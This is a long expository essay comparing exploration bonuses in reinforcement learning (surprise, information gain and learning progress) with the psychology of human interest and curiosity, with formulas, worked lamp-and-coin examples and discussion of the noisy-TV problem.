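# How much of the functional role of human interest exploration bonuses realize

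## Interest, exploration bonuses and what it takes to fill a role

Interest is the momentary state in which something draws a person in and holds them for its own sake. An exploration bonus is an extra numerical reward that some artificial learning systems compute for themselves when they meet something they failed to predict, something informative, or something they are getting better at. Engineers add these bonuses so that a system will explore places where the rewards the engineers care about are rare. The idea dates to the early 1990s and took some vocabulary from psychology. For example, Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of the computer scientists who introduced it, wrote of implementing curiosity and boredom.

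A schoolboy reads that warm water can freeze faster than cold water and has to think of a reason. He tries one explanation, drops it, tries another, and stops hearing the noise in the corridor. When he finds an explanation that satisfies him, his interest fades, but a week later he can still repeat it to a friend. A program with an exploration bonus moves through a simulated maze. One part of it predicts the next camera image, another measures the prediction error, and the program receives the size of that error as reward. It learns to go where its predictions fail. As the corridors become familiar, the errors and the reward shrink, and the program moves on.

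A functionalist sorts mental states into kinds by what they do, whatever they consist of. On that view, whether the boy and the program have a state in common depends on how many of the jobs that interest does in the boy are also done by the bonus in the program, and on how closely the jobs have to match.

### What psychologists mean by interest

Silvan Tomkins, an American psychologist, included interest in his short list of innate affects in the 1960s, alongside fear, anger and joy. Carroll Izard, who built on Tomkins's work, described it as a feeling of being caught up and wanting to investigate, and thought it was one of the most common emotions in everyday life. Later research has concentrated on what causes interest, and much of it is by Paul Silvia. *Knowledge Emotions*, his module in Noba's online psychology textbook, gives the plainest version of his account. Silvia uses appraisal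 theory, which holds that an emotion arises from a quick evaluation of what an event means for the person. To be interested, a person has to find something new or complex and also feel able to make sense of it. If it seems new but they don't feel able to make sense of it, they become confused. When film experts and novices watched the same short festival clips, the experts found them more interesting and less confusing. Surprise requires only that an event be unexpected, so a signal that tracks only unexpectedness matches surprise better than interest.

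A third ingredient, relevance, may be needed. Erdemli, Audrin and Sander (2025) argue in *An Integrative Appraisal Model of Epistemic Curiosity* that a gap in knowledge also has to seem relevant to the person, since "encyclopedias would be addictive" if noticing a gap were enough.

Not everyone agrees that interest and curiosity are emotions. Erdemli and colleagues acknowledge this, but they cite evidence that these states involve a distinctive feeling, a bodily expression, physiological changes and a push to explore. Whether we call them emotions matters little, because, as the philosopher Peter Carruthers points out in *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity*, both are affective states in the broad sense that includes moods, desires, pleasure and pain.

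"Interest" can also mean a disposition. A birdwatcher is interested in birds even while she is asleep. Educational psychologists call this lasting disposition to return to a subject individual interest, and they call the passing state "situational" interest. *From situational interest and state curiosity to personal interest*, a paper of December 2025, describes how repeated episodes of the state can build up the disposition, and how the disposition still needs a trigger, such as an unfamiliar bird call, before the birdwatcher feels anything. From here on, "interest" without an adjective means the passing state. This state is the more natural thing to compare with a bonus, because the agent computes the bonus afresh at each step. A disposition would have to reside in some part of the agent that lasts.

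### Interest and curiosity

Curiosity is the motivation to find something out, and psychologists disagree about whether it differs from interest. The disagreement matters because many of the experiments that bear on interest, including well-known ones on memory, measured curiosity.

Schmidt and Rotgans (2020), in *Epistemic Curiosity and Situational Interest*, directly tested whether curiosity and interest are distinct. They first asked 158 boys aged 12 and 13, at a school in Parramatta, Australia, to rate a coming topic, the physics of heat, on six curiosity items and four interest items. A single factor accounted for all ten items, and when the researchers allowed for two factors, these correlated at .99.

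They then gave 148 older boys the freezing-water puzzle, known as the Mpemba effect. Half read an explanation before the puzzle and half read it after. In the group that saw the puzzle first, curiosity rose from 3.12 to 3.31 on a five-point scale, then fell to 3.04 after the explanation. Interest rose from 3.01 to 3.18, then fell to 2.98. Among the boys who read the explanation first, neither measure changed significantly.

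The two curves look alike, but they rise and fall by only a fifth of a point. The overall analysis showed no significant effect of time or interaction between time and group, and the rise and fall appeared only in follow-up comparisons within the puzzle-first group. A colleague who reviewed the manuscript also objected that the two questionnaires overlap in meaning. The objection has some merit, because "This topic seems fascinating" counts toward curiosity and "I think this topic is interesting" counts toward interest. Schmidt and Rotgans reran the second analysis with one core item from each scale and got largely similar results, which weakens the objection slightly.

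Tang, Renninger and colleagues found a weaker relation when they pooled 24 studies in *The differences and similarities between curiosity and interest*. Curiosity and interest scales correlated at 0.53, so they share a little over a quarter of their variance. The studies differed greatly from one another. The gap between 0.99 and 0.53 may come partly from what the scales measure, since both words cover passing states and lasting traits, and a questionnaire about states should correlate less well with one about traits.

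Those who distinguish curiosity from interest usually appeal to how they feel or how they end. Shin, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Are curiosity and situational interest different*, describe the view that curiosity is an uncomfortable deficit and interest a pleasant experience. Hidi and Renninger (2019), in *Interest Development And Its Relation To Curiosity*, suggest that a person whose curiosity is resolved may stop searching, while someone with a developed interest is likely to continue. Schmidt and Rotgans reply that this second contrast concerns individual interest. They seem right, because a developed interest is a disposition, and nobody disputes that it outlasts a single answer.

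Others treat interest and curiosity as related but not identical. In *The murky distinction between curiosity and interest*, Pekrun defines interest broadly, as intrinsically motivated engagement with any object, content or activity. He defines curiosity more narrowly, as recognizing an information gap, expecting that it may be possible to close it, and wanting to close it for its own sake. Carruthers, whose theory ties curiosity to urges to investigate, suggests a still smaller distinction. Perhaps we call people "interested" when they need only keep paying attention, like a spectator at a good match, and "curious" when finding out takes some further action, such as getting up to see what a crowd is looking at, asking, or searching their memory.

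Ordinary usage partly supports this. Participants in *People's naïve belief about curiosity and interest*, a qualitative study, described interest as more passive than curiosity. But by interest they meant something stable and deep that keeps a person with a topic for a long time, which is closer to the birdwatcher's disposition than to a spectator's attention. Murayama, FitzGibbon and Sakaki (2019), in *Process Account of Curiosity and Interest*, think the search for the right definition is misguided, because curiosity and interest are everyday concepts that never had a scientific definition. They would rather study the underlying learning process.

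None of this settles the matter, but it suggests that a finding about curiosity can serve as evidence about interest when the experiment measured a passing state and the two sides agree on the effect, such as seeking out information or learning it better. The finding cannot serve as evidence when curiosity and interest are supposed to differ in that effect. For example, wanting the answer to a trivia question for twenty seconds is little evidence of how someone stays with a hard problem all afternoon, and an answer that ends curiosity may not end interest in the subject.

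### What interest does and what it is for

Five effects of interest have counterparts we can look for in an agent. People approach what interests them by turning toward it, handling it and asking about it. They persist at difficult tasks even when nobody is paying them to. Their interest fades with mastery, as the Parramatta boys' did once they had the explanation. While it lasts, interest directs their attention, so they don't notice other things. It also strengthens memory. Noba reports that people remember interesting sentences and paragraphs more easily than dull ones.

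Fading is the only item on the list that happens to interest rather than resulting from it. It still belongs there because a functional role includes whatever starts or ends a state. The list leaves out feeling, but a functionalist with a more detailed definition may well insist on including it. When Schmidt and Rotgans counted the concepts in published interest questionnaires, enjoyment was the most common after the word "interest" and its variants.

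*Interest and Interests* (Silvia, 2001) calls interest a capricious emotion with "few, if any, immediate adaptational functions", which makes it awkward to speak of interest's "jobs". Fear helps an animal escape a predator right away, but an interest in stamps or beetles has no such immediate use. Silvia proposes that the benefits come later. By leading people into things they have no present use for, interest builds up their knowledge and widens their skills and experience. His textbook account gives interest something closer to an immediate function, which is to counter anxiety. Unfamiliar things can be unsettling, and a person who always avoided them would learn nothing. The two accounts are compatible, because interest changes what a person does now even though the person mostly benefits years later.

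All five effects stay on the list, because a functional role in the philosopher's sense consists of causes and effects, whether or not the effects are useful at the time. But an agent's bonus should not be graded by the agent's score on the current task. A bonus that leads an agent away from the task to poke at something useless might be a nuisance to the engineer and still do just what interest does in people. Silvia's account does require the agent to accumulate something it can use later. An agent that approached new things, stayed with them and moved on, but kept nothing useful, would have the short-term pattern without the long-term result that, in his view, the pattern is for.

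### Where the bonus sits in an agent

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical score. At each step the agent observes a situation and picks an action, and a component that Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, calls the critic returns a number, the reward. The rule by which the agent picks an action in each situation is its policy. Its objective is to collect as much reward as possible over the future, usually with later rewards counting for less. Since it cannot see the future, it learns a value estimate, a running guess at the total reward to come from a given situation or action. A rise in that guess can reinforce the action that led to it, so learning need not wait for the final payoff. Some agents also learn a world model, which predicts what will happen next and which they can use for planning. The exploration bonus enters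 by simple addition:

total reward = task reward + β × bonus

The designer chooses β, the weight given to the bonus. Suppose a familiar corridor yields a task reward of 0.3 and a prediction error of 0.1, while an unfamiliar one yields no task reward and an error of 0.8. If the bonus is the prediction error and β is 0.5, the total rewards are 0.35 and 0.40, so the agent chooses the unfamiliar corridor. If β is 0.1, the totals are 0.31 and 0.08, and the agent stays in the familiar one. In some experiments, the designer trains the agent on the bonus alone. Surprise, information-gain and learning-progress bonuses measure different things (respectively, the error of a prediction, the change in the agent's beliefs, and the recent improvement in its predictions or skill), but each is multiplied by β and added to any task reward.

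The learning algorithm treats the sum as one number. Schmidhuber presented this as an advantage in 1991, in a passage that Barto quotes, saying that the mechanism that learns ordinary goals also serves for curiosity and "there is no need for devising a separate system". Barto also explains that a reward need not be something external, like a prize. The agent in the formalism is better understood as the reward-learning component inside an animal or robot, and the critic as another part of the same animal or robot, comparable to the brain's reward system. It therefore makes sense to compare a bonus with an inner state.

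An exploration bonus acts more slowly than many inner states do. Barto describes an experiment in which hungry rats learned to run down an alley for food. When the experimenter tested them well fed, they ran slower at once, without first having to discover that the food had become less rewarding. Hunger affected their behavior directly, whereas a reward signal usually affects behavior through learning. If someone sets the bonus weight β to zero in a trained agent, the agent will carry on as before until further learning changes its policy, unless it plans afresh at each step and includes the bonus in its plans. The momentary state is therefore harder to locate than the word "bonus" suggests, because the bonus lasts for one step while its effects on the policy and value estimates can last for the rest of training.

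### Roles, realizers and a test

A doorbell's role in a house is to let the people inside know that somebody is waiting when a visitor presses a button. An electric buzzer, a mechanical bell and a chime on a phone can all fill this same role, so each is a realizer of it. A dog that barks at visitors fills part of the role, but it also barks at cats. If the buzzer breaks and the household still comes to the door because they hear the gravel crunch on the path, then the sound of the gravel has been filling the role.

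Functionalists treat mental states in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) illustrates this with a theory of pain that it calls simplistic. On this theory, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be rid of the state, anxiety, and wincing or moaning. If some kind of nerve activity plays this role in humans and a silicon-based state plays it in a Martian, both creatures can be in pain. Because the role includes relations to other mental states as well as to behavior, a state can fill it only in a system that has those other states. For example, no state can strengthen memory in a system that has no memory. Functionalists differ over how much detail to include in a role and whether to take it from everyday understanding or experimental psychology.

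The doorbell example suggests three questions to ask about each of the five effects. Does the effect occur in agents that have the bonus? Does it disappear when the experimenter removes only the bonus? Does it depend on the same conditions as in people? A yes to the first shows only that there is an effect to explain. The second tests whether the bonus causes the effect, which is easier to study in agents than in people. Nobody can remove only a boy's interest, so Schmidt and Rotgans had to manipulate its cause, by giving the explanation early. The third identifies cases like the barking dog. If people approach what seems both new and comprehensible, and an agent approaches whatever is new, they will often go to the same places for partly different reasons, but they will behave differently when something is new and seems incomprehensible.

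| Verdict | Occurs with the bonus? | Vanishes without it? | Same conditions as in people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filled | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the main |
| Partly filled | Yes, or in part | Yes, or it weakens | Only some of them |
| Filled by another component | Yes | No, something else produces it | Open |
| Unfilled | No | Does not arise | Does not arise |

"Another component" needs a limit, because a bonus always affects behavior through the value estimates and the policy, just as interest works through nerves and muscles. Effects produced this way still count as effects of the bonus. The third verdict is for cases like the gravel, where a separate mechanism, such as a store of past experience that the agent replays during training, would produce the effect without a bonus.

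A trained policy persists after the signal that shaped it is removed, so the second question is also best tested by comparing two agents that learn from scratch and differ only in β. This comparison is harder to interpret for an agent that learns from the bonus alone. With β at zero, it has no reward and learns nothing, so its failure to explore would show only that learning requires some reward. A better control would replace the bonus with a different reward, such as random numbers of about the same size, and test whether the effect remains. Until someone has made a comparison of this kind, a verdict of "filled" can only be provisional.

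## What surprise, information-gain and learning-progress bonuses compute

All three bonuses depend on the world model's prediction of the next observation and on what the agent learns when that observation arrives. They are nearly equivalent in a deterministic world, but diverge when some of what happens is random.

### Surprise and the noisy TV

The standard formula for surprise is

surprise = −log₂ p(s | h)

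Here s is the new observation, h is everything the agent had seen and done before then, and p(s | h) is the probability the world model assigned to s beforehand. With base-2 logarithms, surprise is measured in bits. An observation with probability one half has 1 bit of surprise, one with probability one eighth has 3 bits, and one with probability 1 has none.

When the observation is a camera image, many agents skip the probabilities. The world model produces one predicted image, ŝ, and the bonus is the squared prediction error:

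surprise = ‖s − ŝ‖²

The double bars mean that the program squares the difference at each pixel and adds up the results. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) assumes for its proofs that the model treats its errors as bell-shaped noise of a fixed width. Under that assumption, −log p is the squared error multiplied by one constant, plus another constant.

The best-known modern versions change what the agent has to predict. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (2017) predicts learned features instead of raw pixels. It learns these features by training a network to infer the agent's action from the observations before and after it, so they tend to keep what the agent can affect and drop the rest. Random Network Distillation (2018) trains one network to reproduce the output of a second network with fixed random weights. The error is large for unfamiliar observations and shrinks with repeated visits,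 so this bonus behaves rather like one based on visit counts.

Schmidhuber proposed the original version in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991). He rewarded the agent for its world model's prediction errors, and expected it to get "bored" with a situation once the model had learned to predict it, like the program in the maze. But this fails when the agent comes across something random, because the model can't learn to predict it, so neither the errors nor the reward shrink.

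The usual illustration is a television showing static. Hou and colleagues describe each observation as a part that follows from the situation and the agent's action, plus noise unrelated to either. As the noise grows, it dominates the prediction error. The television may already be on when the agent arrives, or the agent may hold the remote control and learn that pressing a button produces more prediction errors. "Noisy TV" now means any endless source of unpredictable observations from which the agent can learn nothing.

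Noise can attract a surprise-seeking agent even when the agent knows that it is noise. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) proves this for an imaginary machine with an alarm that will ring once or never. At startup the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing with its display. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but then leaves the display blank. If the agent plays instead, the display shows digits and colors according to a random rule that the agent already knows. Either choice yields 2 bits of surprise at the first step. After that, the live display yields another bit every second step and the blank one yields nothing. Every policy that maximizes expected surprise therefore skips the inspection, however the designer discounts later rewards. This preference comes from the reward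 itself and not from poor learning, because the calculation is about ideal agents and involves no training.

### From error to improvement

Schmidhuber saw the problem almost immediately. His *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991) points out that an agent with the earlier reward will concentrate on whatever is inherently unpredictable. He also wanted an agent that would start with the easy parts of its environment and leave the hard ones for later, and an error reward does the reverse. So he added a second module, which estimates how reliable the world model's predictions are in each situation, and he rewarded changes in that estimate. At time t₀ the agent tries to maximize the expected value of

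Σ γ^(t − t₀) Δc(t + 1)

where Δc is the change in estimated reliability that an observation brings about, positive or negative, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later changes less weight.

He tested the idea in a small simulated world with 100 states, where some reactions were random and others followed rules. Rewarding the agent for improvement made the world model's error on the rule-governed reactions fall up to ten times faster than random search did. Random search was the only comparison, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the advantage came from rewarding improvement instead of error.

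Schmidhuber's 2010 retrospective, *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, illustrates the purpose of the change with an agent living among red boxes, each containing a new pattern that is easy to learn, and blue boxes, each containing white noise. An agent rewarded for improvement can learn a simple policy of opening the next unopened red box. Because this policy applies to boxes the agent has never seen, the reward can guide it toward future learning even though the reward measures past learning.

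The same article shows that whether something is noise depends on the learner. The digits of π look random to a program that only counts how often digits follow one another, so it will make no progress on them, but a program that could discover the short algorithm that generates them would make a great deal. Of the three kinds of bonus, learning progress comes closest to the second ingredient in Silvia's account of interest, the feeling of being able to make sense of something, though it measures actual success and not the feeling.

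There are two common ways to compute learning progress. One compares stretches of time:

progress over a window = average error in an earlier window − average error in the latest window

The other compares the model just before and just after it learns from a single observation:

progress from one update = e(s; model before) − e(s; model after)

where e is the error on s, in bits or in any other measure, and both models have to predict the same s. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, criticize the one-update version for looking only at the current observation, because a network can get better at what is in front of it while forgetting what it learned earlier.

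They also show how closely the old and new rewards are related. All of them have the form

reward = current error − baseline

Several of these rewards can be written as the world model's current prediction error minus a baseline. A baseline of zero gives Schmidhuber's error reward, and a baseline equal to the error just after the update gives the one-update improvement reward. Bhaskara and Wang's version trains a separate network to estimate the error that would remain after unlimited training, and uses that estimate as the baseline. For static on a screen, the current error and this baseline are about equal, so the reward is close to zero. Hou and colleagues' Learning Progress Monitoring instead trains a second network to predict the error that the previous version of the world model would have made, and subtracts the current error from that prediction.

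### Information gain

An information-gain bonus requires the agent to have beliefs about how its world works, in the form of probabilities over hypotheses. If θ stands for a hypothesis, such as "this lamp lights 90% of the time", then

information gain = Σ p(θ | h, s) × log₂ [ p(θ | h, s) / p(θ | h) ]

Here p(θ | h) is the probability of the hypothesis before the observation, p(θ | h, s) is its probability afterwards, and Σ means adding up the result for every hypothesis (or integrating, if they form a continuous range). This quantity is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new beliefs from the old. It is zero if the observation doesn't change the beliefs. If an observation rules out two of four equally likely hypotheses, the gain is 1 bit.

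An agent that is deciding where to look needs the average gain it can expect, over all the observations it might make. This average is the mutual information between the next observation and θ. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents it under the heading of "Bayesian surprise", an unfortunate name, because an observation can be very surprising without changing any belief about how the world works. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, state the relation between the two exactly:

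expected surprise = expected information gain + noise

The noise term is the uncertainty about the next observation that would remain if the agent already knew θ. In a deterministic environment it is zero, so surprise and information gain agree on average. This explains why surprise, though a crude bonus, often works well there.

Information gain is hard to compute for an agent with a large world model, because nobody can list every hypothesis that a neural network might represent. VIME, a method from 2016, approximates it by keeping a probability distribution over the network's weights and measuring how far each observation shifts that distribution. Disagreement, from 2019, trains several world models and rewards the agent where their predictions differ. This difference is a proxy for information gain because the models should come to agree once there is nothing left to learn. The drawback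 is that the agent has to train and run several models instead of one.

Researchers draw the line between information gain and learning progress in different places. *Curiosity-Driven Exploration with Information Bottleneck Representations and Matrix-Based Mutual Information* (Meng and Cui, 2026) lists VIME among the learning-progress methods. In 1995, Schmidhuber's group used a reward that compared the probabilities a predictor gave to the next event before and after learning, and Schmidhuber describes this reward as "essentially another measure of learning progress". The distinction is still worth keeping because beliefs can change a lot without predictions improving.

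### A lamp, a coin and a bell

Suppose a learner watches a lamp that lights at random on 90% of trials, a fair coin, and a bell that rings at every press of a button. It has already learned the bell's rule. It knows that the lamp and the coin each have some fixed probability, or bias, but it starts with a uniform prior, so it considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely.

On the first trial, the learner gives the lamp a probability of one half of lighting and the coin a probability of one half of landing heads. Whatever happens, the surprise is −log₂(1/2), or 1 bit. If the lamp lights, high biases become more probable and low ones less so, and the information gain is 1 − 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.28 bits. The gain is the same if the lamp stays dark, or if the coin lands heads or tails. The other 0.72 bits of surprise are noise, as far as the learner can tell.

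Suppose that after 100 trials the lamp has lit 90 times and the coin has landed heads 50 times. With a uniform prior, the predicted probability of success is (successes + 1) / (trials + 2). The learner therefore assigns a probability of 91/102, or about 0.892, to the lamp lighting and 51/102, or 0.5, to the coin landing heads. The table shows the average bonus per trial, in bits, given the true success rates of the lamp and coin. The last column uses the one-update formula, with −log₂ p as the error.

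| Source | Surprise | Information gain | Net fall in surprise since trial 1 | Progress from one update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp, trial 1 | 1.00 | 0.28 | – | 0.42 |
| Coin, trial 1 | 1.00 | 0.28 | – | 0.42 |
| Bell, trial 1 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Lamp, after 100 trials | 0.47 | 0.007 | 0.53 | 0.013 |
| Coin, after 100 trials | 1.00 | 0.007 | 0 | 0.014 |
| Bell, after 100 trials | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

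At the start, each bonus is the same for the lamp and the coin. After 100 trials, the surprise bonus is highest for the coin, then the lamp, then the bell. The information-gain bonus is equal for the lamp and the coin, and close to zero for both, because the learner knows each bias about equally well. Learning progress, measured over the whole period, is highest for the lamp and equal for the coin and the bell. An agent choosing among these three objects would therefore behave differently depending on its bonus, even though each bonus could plausibly be called a formula for curiosity.

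Single trials differ widely, which the averages don't show. After 100 trials, a lamp that lights as usual produces 0.16 bits of surprise and less than 0.001 bits of information. When it fails to light, it produces 3.2 bits of surprise and about 0.06 bits of information, so on that trial the lamp scores higher than the coin on both measures.

Measured learning progress also depends on the length of the window. The lamp's figure of 0.53 covers all 100 trials, but most of the improvement came in the first few. A window covering only trials 90 to 100 would show almost no progress for any of the three sources. Over a short window, learning progress therefore tends to disappear both when the learner has mastered the source and when there was never anything to master.

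In the last column, the coin has a slightly higher figure than the lamp, even though the learner has become no better at predicting the coin. This happens because the one-update formula measures how much better the model predicts an outcome after learning from that same outcome. After one head, the learner raises its probability of heads from one half to two thirds, so in hindsight it "predicts" that head better by log₂(4/3), or 0.42 bits. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that for repeated, independent trials like these, the expected one-update figure is never below the expected information gain. The discrepancy does little harm for an ideal learner, because both figures shrink toward zero as evidence accumulates.

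Bhaskara and Wang say that the one-update reward fades for unlearnable observations as training goes on, but this seems to depend on the learner taking smaller and smaller steps. Suppose a predictor always moves a tenth of the way from its prediction toward the outcome. If it predicts 0.5 for heads and the coin lands heads, which counts as 1, its error drops from 0.5 to 0.45. Even the thousandth toss gives it a similar "improvement". For such a learner the reward is a tenth of the prediction error, so random observations keep earning reward, which is the noisy-TV problem again. Whether a learning-progress bonus resists noise therefore depends on how the designer measures progress.

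### Negative progress and absolute values

Information gain is never negative, and neither is surprise when the possible observations are discrete. Learning progress can be negative, because predictions sometimes get worse. This happens on the first toss of the coin. Before the toss, the learner's prediction of one half happens to be exactly right. Afterwards it gives two thirds to whichever side came up, and its average surprise on the next toss rises from 1 bit to about 1.08, even though the information gain is positive, at 0.28 bits. Hou and colleagues similarly prove that, for world models, a comparison with a single earlier model can be negative even when the information gain is positive, so their method compares the current error with an expected earlier error instead.

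Predictions can also get worse because the world has changed. Suppose the lamp develops a fault after 100 trials and now lights only 10% of the time. The learner still expects it to light, so its average surprise rises from 0.47 to 2.9 bits, and its learning progress is about −2.4. An agent that maximizes signed progress would learn to avoid the lamp just when there was something new to find out about it.

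In *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) propose using the absolute value of learning progress, so that a rise in error of 2.4 bits attracts the agent as strongly as a fall of 2.4 bits. They also cite evidence that people explore more after a sudden change. Chartouny, Khamassi and another colleague had already used the absolute value in machine learning for tasks that change, and other researchers had used it for agents that begin to forget how to do something. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi acknowledge that there is no standard formula for learning progress. Besides prediction error, researchers have measured it by the percentage of correct answers, by competence at reaching a goal, and by the precision of an internal model.

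Using absolute values creates another problem, because rises and falls in surprise both count as progress. Averaged over many runs, surprise at the coin rises from 1 bit to about 1.10 after two tosses, then falls back toward 1. These changes cancel out when signed, but their absolute values add up to about 0.2 bits of "progress", even though the learner has learned nothing from the coin that it can use for prediction.

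The second design in Schmidhuber's 1991 paper avoids this problem. A network learns to predict how the world model's output will change when the model learns, and the reward is the absolute value of that prediction. This averages the changes before taking the absolute value. For a coin, heads push the world model's prediction up and tails push it down, so a well-trained network predicts an average change of zero. If the lamp has a new fault, the changes mostly go in one direction, so the average is not zero and the reward is large. Taking the absolute value of each trial's change would lose this advantage, because the coin's changes would no longer cancel out.

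Viteri and colleagues found a related flaw in a bonus that adds up absolute changes in the agent's beliefs. The bonus can be larger when the agent learns less but in smaller steps. Suppose a prize is behind one of 16 doors, all equally likely. A hint that rules out half of the remaining doors changes the probabilities by a total of 1, so two such hints score 2 and still leave four doors. Revealing the right door immediately scores only 1.875. The logarithmic formula avoids this problem, giving 2 bits for the two hints and 4 for revealing the door.

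### Lasting parameters and passing states

So far, information gain has meant gaining information about something lasting, such as the bias of a coin. An agent can also gain information about a temporary state, such as which side of the coin is up now. The formula is the same, with the current state of the world in place of θ, but the bonus behaves very differently.

Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a fair die. Before each throw, the six faces are equally likely, and afterwards the agent knows which one came up. The information gained is ln 6, or about 1.79 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Each later throw is just as uncertain beforehand, so it yields another ln 6 nats. But the information a learner can expect to gain about the die's lasting bias shrinks as throws accumulate. If a learner with a uniform prior has seen each face 100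 times in 600 throws, it expects only about 0.004 nats of information about the bias from the next throw.

So information gain solves the noisy-TV problem only when the information is about things that last. When the agent sees the current state completely, as it does with the die, information about the state is the same as the surprise of seeing it. An agent with that bonus is no better protected from a television full of static than Schmidhuber's first agent was. Belikov thinks the wider problem, in which an agent settles on some toy that keeps producing reward, probably has no solution inside the agent, and he suggests external limits, such as an energy supply that runs down.

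A bonus meant to build a good world model should target lasting parameters, but one meant to match human curiosity should also reward information about passing states. Someone who gets up to see what a crowd is looking at wants to know about a passing state, and may learn nothing general from it. A bonus that ignored passing states would leave out many ordinary cases like this one.

### Measuring progress without updating the model

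Most learning-progress bonuses require the world model to train while the agent explores, which is slow. Large sequence models, including language models, seem able to avoid this through in-context learning, which means they pick up a pattern from examples in their input without any change to their weights. A program could perhaps measure learning progress by comparing such a model's predictions with and without some part of the record of what the agent has done and seen.

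Elmoznino and colleagues asked whether this can work. They considered a trained model with frozen weights and made the favorable assumption that it predicts exactly as an ideal Bayesian learner would. The program that computes the bonus has access only to the probabilities the model assigns to observations, though it can delete parts of the record before querying the model. The bonus is meant to measure expected information gain about the environment's lasting parameters.

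The one-update formula requires the model to learn from the latest observation and then predict that same observation again from the same starting point. This is a problem because once the observation is in the record, the model predicts what comes after it. In a maze, for example, a record of the walk so far gives the model no way to estimate how likely the current corridor would now be if it were back at the previous corner.

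They therefore tried a different reward, which asks how much an observation helps with everything that follows:

reward = Σ [ log p(later observation | full record) − log p(later observation | record without s) ]

The sum runs over all the observations after s. This formula is easy to compute, but it doesn't distinguish lasting information from temporary information. Suppose someone knows a building by heart and wakes up in one of its rooms. When they look around, they learn nothing new about the building, but they can now predict what is behind the door. The formula counts that as learning. Elmoznino and colleagues show that this extra term remains however long the record gets.

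They then prove that any reward a program can calculate from a finite number of the model's predicted probabilities will, in some environment, have an average that differs from the expected information gain. They do this by constructing two environments in which the reward has the same average value but the agent learns different amounts. The proof applies to environments that are partly random and in which what happens next depends on the current state.

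The difficulty goes away when each result depends only on the action and on θ, as with the lamp and the coin. The program can then add the same action to the record and compute the probability of getting the same result again. After one head, the probability of another head is two thirds, which gives the 0.42 bits in the table. This overestimates the information gain, which is 0.28 bits. The formula that deletes an observation underestimates it, giving 0.08 bits on average if one more toss follows and approaching 0.28 as more tosses follow. In Mastermind, a code-breaking game with this structure, agents trained on either reward did about as well as agents trained directly on the task. Agents trained on plain surprise also did about as well until the researchers added noise.

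The impossibility result rules out only exact measures that a program can compute from the model's predictions. A somewhat inaccurate bonus might still lead an agent to explore well. Elmoznino and colleagues suggest that one might instead read the model's internal activations, which may contain some trace of its beliefs about the environment. Without something of that kind, an agent built on a frozen sequence model could learn from its surroundings, but its bonus could not measure exactly how much it had learned.

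## Choosing what to explore

People approach what interests them, and an exploration bonus leads an agent toward whatever yields the bonus. Whether the bonus serves the same function as interest depends on whether it draws agents to the same sorts of things that interest people.

### What people find interesting

In Silvia's account, people feel interested when something is novel or complex and they feel able to make sense of it. Appraisal researchers call the second condition coping potential. A study of 24 emotion words in 27 countries also linked interest to coping potential, but the other two factors it found were relevance to one's goals and departure from what is normal or proper.

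*Comparing competing characterizations suggests there might be more than one type* (Dukes, Audrin and colleagues, 2024) compared two models of interest in four studies with 993 people. The smaller model predicts interest from novelty and coping potential. The larger one adds pleasantness, goal relevance and violation of norms.

In the first study, 66 people read ten passages from *Men Are from Mars, Women Are from Venus* and rated each one for interest and for the five appraisals. Coping potential predicted interest in the smaller model, but not in the larger model, which added the other three appraisals. Of those three, pleasantness and goal relevance predicted interest. Novelty unexpectedly predicted lower interest. In the larger model, a passage rated one point newer on the seven-point scale was about half a point less interesting. Dukes and colleagues don't explain this in their main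 text. Perhaps readers of a book about relationships are more interested in passages that remind them of their own relationships.

The researchers then questioned 200 people leaving cinemas and 189 leaving ice-hockey matches, and asked 41 others to keep a diary of interesting things for a week. The larger model fitted better in all three groups. Pleasantness and goal relevance predicted interest in every group, coping potential predicted it only among the hockey spectators, and novelty predicted it in none. In the last study, 496 people recalled a recent event that had interested them. The larger model explained 18% of the variation in how intense their interest was, compared with 0.7% for the smaller model. Only goal relevance was a significant predictor.

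These results are stronger evidence for relevance than against Silvia's account. The diarists and the people in the last study described only events that had interested them, so those studies compared more and less interesting events but included no dull ones. The coping question also changed from study to study. In the last one, people were asked whether human action could have avoided or changed the event's consequences, which has little to do with feeling able to understand something.

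Dukes and colleagues also tentatively suggest that there are several types of interest. The diary entries fell into three groups, which they call achievement interest (working on a sudoku), morbid interest (slowing down to look at a car accident) and epistemic interest (watching a documentary). Epistemic interest combined pleasantness with fairly high novelty, coping potential and relevance. An exploration bonus has the best chance of matching this type.

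Surprise and information gain roughly track novelty, and learning progress roughly tracks coping potential, but none of the three bonuses tracks relevance. Something that helps with the task raises the task reward but leaves the bonus unchanged. If the wallpaper in a maze has a learnable pattern, the agent gets the same bonus whether or not the pattern shows the way out. A person who wanted to get out would find the pattern itself more interesting if it showed the way.

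### A free choice among four activities

Ratings measure what people call interesting, but not what they do when they are free to choose. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) let 382 people choose among four families of cartoon monsters. On each trial, participants picked a family, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked, and immediately learned whether they were right.

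The families differed in difficulty. In the easiest, the monsters differed in one feature, which determined which food they liked. For example, monsters with a big flame might like fries, while those with a small flame might like salad. In the second family, two features varied but only one mattered. In the third, the food depended on both features together. In the fourth, the program chose the food at random every time, so there was nothing to learn.

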